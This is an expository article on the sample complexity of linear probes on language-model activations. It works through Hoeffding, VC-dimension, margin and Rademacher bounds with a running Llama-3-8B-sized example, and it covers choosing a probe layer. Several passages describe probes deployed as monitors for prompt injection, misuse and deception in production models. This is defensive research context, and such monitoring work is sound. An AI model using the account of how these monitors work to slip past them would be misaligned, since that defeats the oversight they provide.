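# How many labelled examples a linear probe needs, and what choosing the best layer adds

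## Linear probes, layers and what "enough examples" means

A linear probe is a linear classifier that uses a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The network stays frozen, so training changes only the probe's few thousand weights. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds and at which stage of its computation, and AI companies run them as cheap monitors on their language models. Both uses require labelled examples, which take money or expert time to produce. Learning theory gives several widely different answers to the question of how many a probe needs.

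### Activations and layers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of L layers. Each layer uses the previous layer's vectors to compute a new vector for every token, called an activation vector or hidden state. The number of coordinates in this vector is the hidden dimension, d, which is the same at every layer in most language models.

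A probe works at one layer and usually gives one answer for a whole text, so its designer must decide which tokens to use and how to combine them. Kale and Vishwanath (2026, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*) train probes to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails or web pages an AI agent reads. They use the vector at the last token before the agent's reply begins. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) define a linear probe that scores every token and averages the scores.

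The running example is a model with L = 32 layers and activation vectors of length d = 4,096, the same dimensions as Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The property of interest has two equally common classes. When the model processes a prompt once (a forward pass), it computes the activations of all 32 layers. Saving one token's vector from each layer yields 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per prompt. A prompt's label is the same at every layer, so a thousand labelled prompts supply a thousand training examples for each layer. Training a probe at every layer therefore takes more storage and computing than training one, but no extra forward passes or training labels.

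### Fitting a probe

At a given layer the probe consists of a weight vector w with d coordinates and an offset b, which makes 4,097 numbers in the running case. It computes the score w·x + b for an activation vector x and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It turns the score into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and then minimises, over the n training examples,

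−(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label of example i. The last term is the L2 penalty. It makes long weight vectors expensive, and λ sets how expensive. The whole expression is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

When there are fewer examples than coordinates, some plane will almost always separate the two classes of training examples perfectly. Doubling w and b then makes every prediction more confident and lowers the first term, no matter how many times it is repeated. The penalty keeps w and b from growing without limit, which gives the problem a definite solution. Kale and Vishwanath used a fairly strong penalty in their own classifier (C = 0.05, where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength). Kramár and colleagues ran gradient descent for 1,000 passes over the training data and saw at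 most mild overfitting on their validation sets.

A simpler probe, called the difference-of-means or mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation. Its direction is the mean activation vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples, θ = μ₁ − μ₀, and the score for an activation vector x is θ·x. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) puts the boundary at θ·x = 0, a plane through the origin, and fits each probe to 1,600 sentences. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), on deception detection, instead applies a threshold to the score. With balanced classes, the natural threshold is halfway between the scores of the two means. The mass-mean probe ignores how the coordinates vary together within each class, which logistic regression can exploit. This may explain why logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (another linear classifier) were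 the most accurate in a comparison on true and false statements in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), while the mass-mean probe was reasonable but less accurate.

### Where probes came from and what they are for

The idea dates from 2016, when Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the probes' validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured, almost never rising along the way.

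Deeper layers gave better results when Alain and Bengio probed for the classes that the network was trained to output. For other properties, the best layer is often not the deepest. In a 2024 experiment described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues found that the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B were the most predictive of whether a statement is true. Accuracy also peaked in the middle layers of every model in *How Context Shapes Truth*. A 32-layer model has many middle layers, so researchers commonly train a probe at each layer and keep the best.

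Early probing work on language models looked for grammar. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes how probing moved from parts of speech and verb tense in BERT, an early transformer, to time, space and truth in later models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell (2023) with extending probes to truthfulness. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), add the probe's direction to the activations of a false statement and check whether the model then treats the statement as true.

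By 2026 probes were in practical use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends them as more direct than unsupervised feature-finding when the concept of interest is already fixed. The results of Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes that Google deployed in Gemini, although the researchers' best probes were more complex than a plain linear one. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on the tool outputs of many of its products. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model already computes and so add almost no computation. A slower check that uses more compute can then be limited to what the probe flags. The labels may also remain useful after the model is replaced. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests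 ranked prompts about as well on two successors of the model they were trained on, across four model families.

### Errors, tolerances and three sets of data

The true error of a probe is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from the same source. It can only be estimated, by counting mistakes on a sample. Training error is the share of mistakes on the examples used to fit the probe. Excess error is the probe's true error minus that of the best linear probe at the same layer. Suppose the best possible linear probe at layer 20 errs on 12% of fresh examples and the fitted one on 15%. The excess error is three percentage points. More labels can reduce only those three points, because the other 12 are the lowest error any linear probe can reach at that layer.

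Guarantees in learning theory have two tolerances. ε is the error we accept, and δ is the probability with which we allow the guarantee to fail. δ cannot be zero, because an unlucky draw of examples can always misrepresent the source. In the running case, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound gives a number of independent examples after which the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the realizable case, where some linear probe makes no errors, ε limits the true error. In the agnostic case, which drops that assumption, ε limits the excess error. At layer 20 above, a probe that errs 17% of the time would satisfy an agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.05.

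Careful experimenters divide their labelled examples into a training set to fit the probes, a validation set to choose among them, and a test set used only at the end to report the result. Kramár and colleagues let no prompt appear in more than one of the three. Kale and Vishwanath choose the layer on a held-out 20% of their training data. Scores there are near perfect at most layers, and among layers within 0.005 of the best they take the one nearest the middle of the model. When labels are scarce, cross-validation can replace a separate validation set. The experimenter divides the training data into parts and scores each part with a probe fitted on the others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* picks its layer this way, using cross-validated AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

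So a claim that "a thousand examples were enough" could mean three different things:

- Enough to train a probe: at a given layer, the fitted probe's excess error is at most ε. The dimension, the margin and the strength of the signal are rival accounts of what sets this number.
- Enough to choose a layer: the layer with the best validation score is nearly as good as the oracle layer, the one whose trained probe has the lowest true error. The number of layers matters here, though only slowly.
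- Enough to report a score: the share of mistakes on the test set lies within ε of the finished probe's true error.

The numbers can differ by orders of magnitude for the same model and property, and the label budget has to cover all three purposes. Reporting is the easiest of the three to settle.

### Measuring one finished probe

Suppose the probe is finished, and n fresh examples arrive, independent of one another and of everything that went into building it. On each of them the probe is either right or wrong. Its observed error is then the average of n independent zeros and ones whose expected value is the true error, as with tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far such an average can stray:

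P(|observed error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In the running case, ln(2/0.01) = ln 200 ≈ 5.30 and 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, so n is about 1,060 test examples. This number doesn't depend on the hidden dimension, because each of the probe's predictions is scored only as right or wrong. A probe on 40,960 coordinates would need the same 1,060 examples.

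The number of examples needed depends much more on ε than on δ. Cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the requirement by 25, to about 26,500, whereas cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it only to about 1,520. The formula is also somewhat cautious, because it must hold for any true error, including the least favourable value of one half. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through a similar example (error within 0.01, 95% confidence) and gets roughly 15,000 examples from Hoeffding's inequality and 10,000 from the normal approximation. For the running case, the normal approximation gives about 660 at worst, and roughly 130 if the true error is near 5%. But the true error isn't known in advance, and only the formula's figure of 1,060 is guaranteed to be enough.

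### Why training error needs a different theory

The same formula does not apply to the training set. If a probe is fitted on 1,060 examples and its error rate is measured on those same examples, the true error may not be within 0.05 of that rate, and the gap can be as large as any gap between two error rates.

For example, suppose we label the 1,060 prompts by tossing a coin. No probe can predict a fresh toss, so every probe has a true error of 0.5. But a probe makes no training errors if its weights satisfy w·xᵢ + b = +1 for each example labelled heads and −1 for each labelled tails. These are 1,060 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, so a solution exists unless the activation vectors happen to be linearly dependent. Hoeffding's inequality, misapplied to this probe, would put the chance of a 0.5 gap between training and true error on 1,060 examples at about 1 in 10²³⁰, yet the gap appears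 for every sequence of tosses.

The inequality is correct, but it requires a probe fixed before the examples arrive. Fitting breaks this condition because it searches all possible probes for one that makes few mistakes on these particular examples. In 2016, Alain and Bengio advised reducing the number of features in some early layers of their networks, which had millions, because measurements from a probe that can fit random labels would be meaningless. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this problem by assigning each word type a random label that the representation could not encode, so any success must come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes did worse on the random labels than small neural networks of similar tagging accuracy, a sign that they memorised less. Using a linear probe therefore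 helps, but the coin-toss example shows that it doesn't by itself prevent memorisation with 4,096 coordinates and a thousand examples.

To trust a probe's training error, we need a bound that holds for every linear probe at once, so that it applies to whichever one the fitting selects. The bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no probe's training error differs from its true error by more than ε. Dive into Deep Learning calls this uniform convergence and points out that a linear classifier's weights vary continuously, so the class is infinite and its members can't be counted. The classical measure of the class's variety that replaces a count is the VC dimension, which makes the number of examples needed depend on the hidden dimension again.

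## The view that the number grows with the hidden dimension

The most cautious way to choose the number of labels is to assume only that the training examples are drawn independently from the source on which the probe will later be used. The number needed then grows in proportion to the hidden dimension, because each extra coordinate gives the probe another way to fit its training examples by chance, and only more examples can rule out these chance fits. A model with d = 8,192 would need about twice as many labels as the running case, whatever property is being probed. This view is pessimistic, but theorems support it with both upper and lower bounds. If a perfect linear probe exists, some fixed multiple of d/ε examples is always enough to find a good one, and for some data sources no method can succeed with fewer than a fixed fraction of d/ε.

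### Points that a probe can label in every way

Three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, can be divided into positives and negatives in eight ways, and a straight line can produce all eight. With any four points, a line can't produce every division. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Lines on paper have VC dimension 3, and linear probes on d coordinates have VC dimension d + 1.

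A linear probe can fit every possible labelling of some set of d + 1 points. One such set is the origin and the d points that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others. Let y₀ be the label (+1 or −1) we want at the origin, and yᵢ the label we want at the point on axis i. Set the offset b to y₀/2 and each weight wᵢ to yᵢ. The score is then y₀/2 at the origin and yᵢ + y₀/2 at the point on axis i, so its sign matches the label we want at every point.

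Radon's theorem rules out d + 2 points, because it states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups such that some weighted average of the first group is also a weighted average of the second. The proof uses numbers aᵢ, one per point xᵢ and not all zero, that satisfy Σaᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σaᵢ = 0. Such numbers exist because these are d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns. The points with positive aᵢ form one group and the rest form the other. Moving the negative terms to the other side of each equation and dividing by the sum of the positive aᵢ gives a single point that is a weighted average of both groups.

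Suppose a probe gave every point in the first group a positive score and every point in the second a negative score. Because scores are linear, the shared point would have to score both above and below zero. No probe can therefore produce this labelling, so the VC dimension is exactly d + 1. We call this number D, and it is 4,097 in the running case.

### From labellings to a guarantee

On n given activation vectors, linear probes can produce only finitely many different labellings. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of labellings they can produce on any n points. Up to n = D it equals 2ⁿ. Beyond that, Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians proved independently around 1970, limits it:

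Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, D) ≤ (en/D)^D

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Exponential growth in n gives way to polynomial growth. A million vectors have 2^1,000,000 possible labellings, a number with 301,030 digits. The number that linear probes can produce has at most about 11,600 digits. Almost every labelling of a million vectors is thus beyond any linear probe.

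The count alone does not give a guarantee, because true error concerns all possible inputs, not just n of them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, used an imaginary second sample to get from the count to a guarantee. In the realizable case, the danger is that some probe makes no mistakes on the n training examples even though its true error exceeds ε.

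1. Imagine n further examples. Once n is above 8/ε (160 here), a probe with true error above ε makes at least εn/2 mistakes on them with probability at least one half. The chance that a misleading probe exists is therefore at most twice the chance that some probe makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εn/2 on the second.
2. Only these 2n points now matter, and on them linear probes produce at most Π(2n) labellings.
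3. Take any one of those labellings that has at least εn/2 mistakes. The two samples come from the same source, so we can pair their members and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member belongs to which sample. All the mistakes land in the second sample with probability at most 2^(−εn/2).
4. Adding up over all the labellings, the chance that a misleading probe exists is at most 2·Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2).

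Setting this equal to δ and using Sauer's lemma gives

n = (2/ε)·(D·log₂(2en/D) + log₂(2/δ))

The unknown n appears on both sides, but it is easy to find numerically. In the running case it is about 1.85 million. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), give a formula that needs no such search:

n = max( (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8D/ε)·log₂(13/ε) )

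The first term is about 612 and the second about 5.26 million, so the guarantee starts at roughly 5.3 million labelled examples. The extra 3.4 million come from using a simpler formula. Either number covers every linear probe that makes no training mistakes, however the experimenter found it, on any source of data for which a perfect linear probe exists. Raising the confidence by cutting δ to one in a billion would leave the 5.26 million unchanged, but doubling the hidden dimension would double it.

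### A source that defeats every method

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues showed in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989) that the number of examples needed does depend on dimension, although the guarantee's requirement of millions might reflect a wasteful proof. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learning method has some source of data on which it needs at least (D − 1)/(32ε) examples, or 2,560 in the running case. The result holds for methods with unlimited computing power and for methods whose output is not a linear probe.

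The proof constructs the source from D points that linear probes can shatter, one of which has probability 1 − 8ε. In the running case, 60% of prompts have that activation vector. The other 40% are spread evenly over 4,096 rare vectors, so each appears on average once in 10,240 prompts. A coin toss decides each rare vector's label. Some linear probe fits the labels perfectly, whatever they are, because probes shatter the set. But the label of one rare vector gives no information about the label of another, so a learner can only guess the labels of those it has not seen.

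About 1,024 of the 2,560 examples fall on rare vectors, so the learner has seen fewer than half of the 4,096 and gets half of the unseen ones wrong on average. The proof needs only an average error of 2ε to show that the error exceeds ε more than one time in seven. The actual average error on this source is higher, about 16% after 2,560 examples, and it falls to 5% only after about 14,200. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues mention a modified proof for average error, which raises the lower bound to (D − 1)/(2eε), about 15,000 examples.

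### Closing the gap between 2,560 and 5.3 million

In the two results of 1989, the sufficient number of examples grows as (D/ε)·log(1/ε) and the necessary number as D/ε, so their ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. Hanneke (2015) proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* that the smaller rate is sufficient. For any class of VC dimension D, a number of examples proportional to (D + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough.

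Hanneke's method, which builds on one by Hans Simon, trains many classifiers and takes a majority vote. It divides the examples into four parts and forms three groups of classifiers. Each group trains on the first part and two of the other three, so the part that one group leaves out is in the training data of the other two. If one group is wrong about some region of activation space, the part it left out will contain examples from that region. The other two groups have fitted those examples, so they are unlikely to repeat the mistake. Within each group, the method then divides the first part in the same way and keeps subdividing it.

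For probing, this theorem's rate matters more than the number of examples it gives. The proof has a constant of 1,800, so the guarantee requires 148 million examples in the running case, 28 times the 1989 figure. It would require fewer examples than the older formula only once ε fell to about 10⁻⁶⁷. With about a million examples, the method would train 59,049 probes and take their majority vote, which would not be a linear probe.

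An ordinary linear probe can achieve the same rate. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the plane that separates the training examples with the widest gap on either side. At most D of the examples determine this plane, and refitting without any of the others doesn't change it. Suppose we leave out each of n + 1 examples in turn, train on the other n and test on the one left out. The SVM can be wrong only when the missing example is one of the D that determine the plane. Its average true error after training on n examples is therefore at most D/(n + 1). About 82,000 examples are enough for an average error of 5%.

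Chervonenkis dated this result to 1966. Long and Long (2020) proved in *On the Complexity of Proper Distribution-Free Learning of Linear Classifiers* that it is almost the best possible. For any method that outputs a linear classifier, there is some source on which its average error is at least d/n, minus a vanishing term. The worst-case average error for a perfectly separable property is therefore known almost exactly, and reducing it to ε = 0.05 takes 20 examples per coordinate.

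An average of 5% still allows some training sets to turn out much worse. In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in effect whether the SVM also attains the optimal rate when the error must be small with probability 1 − δ. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved that it does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the SVM's true error is below

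(2/(n − 2D))·(D·ln 4 + ln(1/δ))

In the running case this falls to 0.05 at about 236,000 examples, an eighth of the 1.85 million in the guarantee for an arbitrary probe that makes no training mistakes. The difference shows that much of the 5.3 million comes from allowing for the worst possible choice among the probes that fit. Because the comparison is between proofs, it does not establish that SVMs need an eighth as many labels as other probes in practice.

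### When no linear probe is perfect

All these guarantees assume that some linear probe classifies every input from the source correctly. Suppose instead that the best linear probe at layer 20 errs on 12% of fresh examples, as in the earlier illustration. The aim is then an error rate at most ε above that 12%, and the number of labelled examples needed grows as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε.

This is because a mistake no longer disqualifies a probe. When a perfect probe exists, one mistake rules out a candidate, and a given probe with a true error of 5% has less than a 1% chance of classifying 90 examples without a mistake. At layer 20 every candidate makes mistakes, so the training data must be sufficient to distinguish a probe that errs 12% of the time from one that errs 17% of the time. On 90 examples, an error rate of 12% has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, which can easily hide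 a difference of 5 points. The standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving ε takes four times as many examples.

The optimal rate for the agnostic case is (D + ln(1/δ))/ε². Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, credits it to Michel Talagrand's 1994 work and extends it to classifiers that may be undefined on some inputs. The simple rule of choosing the probe with the fewest training mistakes attains this rate. In the running case, the rate gives about 1.64 million labelled examples, multiplied by a constant that it does not specify.

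The older uniform convergence theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis has explicit constants. In its usual form, the chance that some probe's training error is off by more than t is at most 4·Π(2n)·exp(−t²n/8). To keep the excess error within ε we need t = ε/2, because the chosen probe's training error may be too low by up to t while the best probe's is too high by up to t. This requires about 720 million examples in the running case. Strictly, the guarantee does not cover logistic regression, which minimises a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes.

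The gap between the rates 1/ε and 1/ε² is bridged by the error of the best probe, L*. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose excess error is at most a constant times

√(L*·K/n) + K/n, where K is roughly D + ln(1/δ)

When L* = 0, only the second term remains, which gives the realizable rate. When L* is well above ε, the first term dominates. At L* = 0.12, the first term falls to 0.05 at about 197,000 examples and the second at 82,000, again ignoring constants. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) had already found that the lower bound on the error of any method depends on L*. The new learner matches such lower bounds up to a constant. The earlier bound in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) exceeded them by a power of a logarithm in the second term.

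Someone training a probe gains little from the new algorithm. The constant in its guarantee is 2 × 10⁸, so at L* = 0.12 the guarantee, taken literally, starts at about 8 × 10²¹ examples. The algorithm's output is also not, in general, a linear probe. Choosing the probe that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples is worse by a factor of only √(log(1/L*)) in the main term, which is about 1.5 at L* = 0.12.

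The labels in many probing datasets are not random, but for linear probes this does not remove the square in 1/ε². A statement about geography, for example, is either true or false, and the best probe errs only because the boundary is not flat. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The rate improves to 1/ε, up to logarithms, when any two classifiers in the class disagree on at most a fixed number of inputs. Linear probes fail that condition, since two different planes disagree on an entire wedge of activation space. A 2014 result by Ben-David and Urner shows that such classes need at least ln(1/δ)/ε² examples, up to a constant, and some need the full D/ε². Even when every label is fixed, the labels of new prompts can be as hard to predict as coin tosses, and memorising the labels of past prompts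 doesn't help.

### Perfect scores on random labels

VC dimension concerns the largest set that probes can shatter, and one specially arranged set is enough to establish it. In 1965 Thomas Cover proved something stronger, which applies to almost any set of activation vectors. Suppose that n points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. The number of labellings that a linear probe can produce on them is then exactly

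2·[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)]

out of 2ⁿ. The fraction of labellings within the probe's reach is therefore the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

This probability is 1 up to n = d + 1, so a probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 prompts. It is exactly one half at n = 2(d + 1), or 8,194 prompts. The share of labellings a probe can fit falls sharply around that point, from about 98.5% for 8,000 prompts to about 1.2% for 8,400.

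Cover's theorem thus extends the earlier coin-toss example from 1,060 prompts to 4,097. With 3,000 prompts, coin-toss labels would give a perfect training score at all 32 layers, provided that the vectors there are in general position. A perfect training score on that many prompts is therefore no evidence that the network represents the property, and training accuracy can't identify the best layer.

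With much larger training sets, by contrast, high training accuracy implies that the network's activations carry information about the labels. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues this from information theory. N coin-toss labels contain N bits, and a probe's parameters can hold only a limited amount of information, so the best accuracy on random labels must fall towards 50% as N grows.

Training accuracy on random labels falls more slowly than Cover's sharp threshold might suggest, because the threshold applies only to perfect fits. With d = 4,096, a probe fitted by least squares still reproduces about 80% of random labels on 10,000 prompts and about 58% on 100,000, so a training accuracy of 80% on 10,000 balanced examples would not be evidence that the probe had found a real pattern.

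### Whether real activations are this hard

*The Probe Paradigm* (Rege, 2024), a workshop paper, sets up a formal framework for using probes to explain generative models, derives results on how many examples the probes need, and proves that probing strategies have significant worst-case limitations in high-dimensional spaces. Rege concludes that comprehensive audits of complex generative models might be hard even for auditors with full access to the internal representations. This matters most to an auditor who has to check for every concept a model might represent, including ones whose labels follow no convenient pattern. It matters less to someone interested in a single property, who only needs to know whether that property is one of the hard ones to probe.

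There is good reason to doubt that the worst case behind the lower bound is typical of language models. In that case, most prompts would produce the same activation vector, and the rest would fall on 4,096 isolated vectors with unrelated labels. But researchers probe for truth or harmful intent because they expect many different prompts with the same label to shift the activations in a similar direction. If they do, each labelled example is informative about prompts outside the training set. The theorem of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues states that a bad source exists for every method, which does not establish 2,560 examples as the minimum for any particular property. The grammaticality probes described earlier used only 1,600 sentences.

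*Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (2025) develops this objection by examining the activations. It compares the gap between the task-relevant directions and the others with the error in estimating the task-relevant directions from a finite sample. A probe should be stable when the gap is larger than the error and abruptly become unreliable when it isn't. Controlled experiments confirmed this, but on synthetic data, where the relevant quantities can be computed exactly.

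Nobody knows before labelling whether a property is easy, but finding out afterwards takes only the 1,060 test examples given by Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the source. An experimenter can therefore start with a few hundred labels, test the probe, and collect more if the result is poor. The worst-case numbers are still the only ones available to someone who must promise success in advance and knows nothing about the activations. Someone who does know something about them can often rule out the hard source. To fit arbitrary labels on 4,096 points, a plane has to pass very close to some of them, but it does not need to if a wide gap separates the two classes.

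## The view that the margin sets the number

On this view, the number of labels a probe needs depends on the size of the margin relative to the length of the activation vectors. The margin is the distance from the plane that separates the two classes to the nearest example. If every activation vector has length at most R and some plane separates the classes with a margin of at least γ, the number of examples needed grows with (R/γ)², regardless of how many coordinates the vectors have. Learning theorists developed the idea to explain why support vector machines often work well even in spaces with infinitely many dimensions, where bounds based on VC dimension give no guarantee.

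### The perceptron's mistake bound

The oldest result of this kind concerns the perceptron, a learning method that Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. It starts with the weight vector w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time. When w misclassifies an example x with label y (+1 or −1), the method replaces w with w + yx. Otherwise it leaves w unchanged. We can drop the offset b by giving every activation vector an extra coordinate equal to 1.

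Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many examples it sees. Here R is the length of the longest example, and γ is the margin with which some vector v of length 1 separates the classes, so that y(v·x) ≥ γ for every example x with label y = ±1. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof.

1. Each mistake adds y(v·x) to v·w, which is at least γ. After M mistakes, v·w is at least Mγ, and so is the length of w.
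2. Each mistake changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The first part is zero or negative, because w misclassified x, so the increase is at most R². After M mistakes, the length of w is at most R√M.
3. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

The number of coordinates appears nowhere in the proof, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out.

A limit on mistakes also limits error, because each new example tests a probe fitted only to earlier ones. Over n independent examples, the successive probes have an average true error of at most (R/γ)²/n. If R/γ = 10, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, and 2,000 examples bring the average error down to at most 5%, compared with the 82,000 examples calculated from the dimension.

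The margin does not always give a smaller number than the hidden dimension. In the running case the hidden dimension is 4,096, so (R/γ)² is smaller only if R/γ is below 64.

### Why a wide margin limits memorisation

A probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 activation vectors in general position, but it cannot fit every labelling with a wide margin. Suppose that for every labelling of n vectors, some w of length 1 achieves a margin of at least γ. Adding up yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ over the n vectors shows that the sum Σyᵢxᵢ has length at least nγ. If the labels are chosen by tossing coins, the cross terms cancel on average, so the average squared length of the sum is Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nR² when no vector is longer than R. Some labelling must therefore give a sum no longer than R√n. This means nγ ≤ R√n, so n can be at most (R/γ)², which takes the place of the VC dimension.

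By the same calculation, a perfect fit to the 1,060 prompts with coin-toss labels has a margin that averages at most about R/33. Random labels would allow a margin of R/10 on that many prompts less than one time in ten. Unlike a perfect training score alone, a perfect score with a wide margin is therefore evidence that the network represents the property.

### A bound for probes that make mistakes

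The perceptron bound assumes that a separating plane exists. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match coin-toss labels, removes this assumption. For probes whose weight vector has length at most Λ, it is the average over random signs σᵢ = ±1 of

max over ‖w‖ ≤ Λ of (1/n) Σ σᵢ(w·xᵢ) = (Λ/n)·‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖

The two sides are equal because the best w points in the direction of the sum. The sum's average length is at most R√n, as we just saw, so the complexity is at most ΛR/√n.

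*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof of the resulting guarantee into three parts. Changing one training example can only slightly change the largest difference between training and true error over all probes, so this difference stays close to its average. An imaginary second sample, as in the proof of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, then turns that average into a comparison with random signs and contributes a factor of 2. The last part substitutes the complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ, every probe in the class satisfies

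true error ≤ training ramp loss + 2ΛR/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The ramp loss of an example is 1 if the probe misclassifies it, 0 if the score is at least 1 on the correct side, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. A score of 1 corresponds to a distance of 1/Λ from the plane, so Λ takes the place of 1/γ, and ΛR takes the place of R/γ. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Lean to check the general argument and its application to linear predictors.

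With ΛR = 10 again, the complexity term is 20/√n, which falls to 0.05 only at 160,000 examples. Including the last term, with δ = 0.01, raises the requirement to about 248,000. So a bound that doesn't include the dimension can require more labels than the 82,000 or 236,000 that the dimension-based bounds gave for SVMs. This is mainly because it allows for training mistakes, which makes the number of examples grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

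### Sharper margin bounds

When a plane does separate the training examples, much better guarantees exist. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1974 that removing a training example can change the SVM's plane for at most (R/γ)² of the examples. The leave-one-out argument from the previous section then limits the SVM's average error to about (R/γ)²/n. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, turned this into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. Writing k for (R/γ)², the SVM's true error is at most

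(2/(n − 2k))·(k·ln 4 + 2·ln(k + 2) + ln(1/δ))

This closely resembles the earlier SVM bound, with k in place of D. Both R and γ come from the training set, so an experimenter can compute the guarantee after fitting the probe. The table gives the number of examples each bound requires for ε = 0.05, with δ = 0.01 in the last two columns.

| R/γ | SVM, average error | SVM, with 99% probability | Rademacher bound |
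|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 6,300 | 248,000 |
| 30 | 18,000 | 52,000 | 1.7 million |
| 64 | 82,000 | 236,000 | 7.1 million |

Real data often fall between these cases, with a wide margin for most examples and a few exceptions. Let L be the fraction of training examples that are misclassified or closer to the plane than γ, and let K = (R/γ)²/n. Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson's Rademacher bound of 2002 limits the true error to L plus a multiple of √K, leaving out the term for δ. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, replaced √K with √(L·K·ln n) + K·ln n, which is smaller when L is small. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, reduced it further to

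√(L·K·ln(e/L)) + K·ln(e/K)

and this matches a known lower bound up to a constant. With R/γ = 10, 160,000 examples and L = 1%, the three expressions give 0.025, 0.016 and 0.011, ignoring constants. Larsen and Schalburg concede that one might call their improvement small. Their result matters mainly because it settles how the error depends on the margin.

The proof by Grønlund and colleagues shows another way that the margin replaces the dimension. They multiply the activations and the weights by a random matrix that shortens both to roughly (R/γ)²·ln n coordinates. For nearly all examples, this changes the score by less than half the margin, so an example that was well clear of the plane stays on the same side. They then round the shortened weights to a grid, which leaves a finite number of probes that they can count.

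Grønlund and colleagues also proved that the factor ln n cannot be removed for separable data, whereas Hanneke and Kontorovich's bound has no such factor. Both results can hold because the first concerns bounds that cover every plane with a wide margin on the training examples, while the second covers only the plane that the SVM chooses. For some sources, one of the wide-margin planes classifies new examples poorly, and a bound that covers them all has to allow for it.

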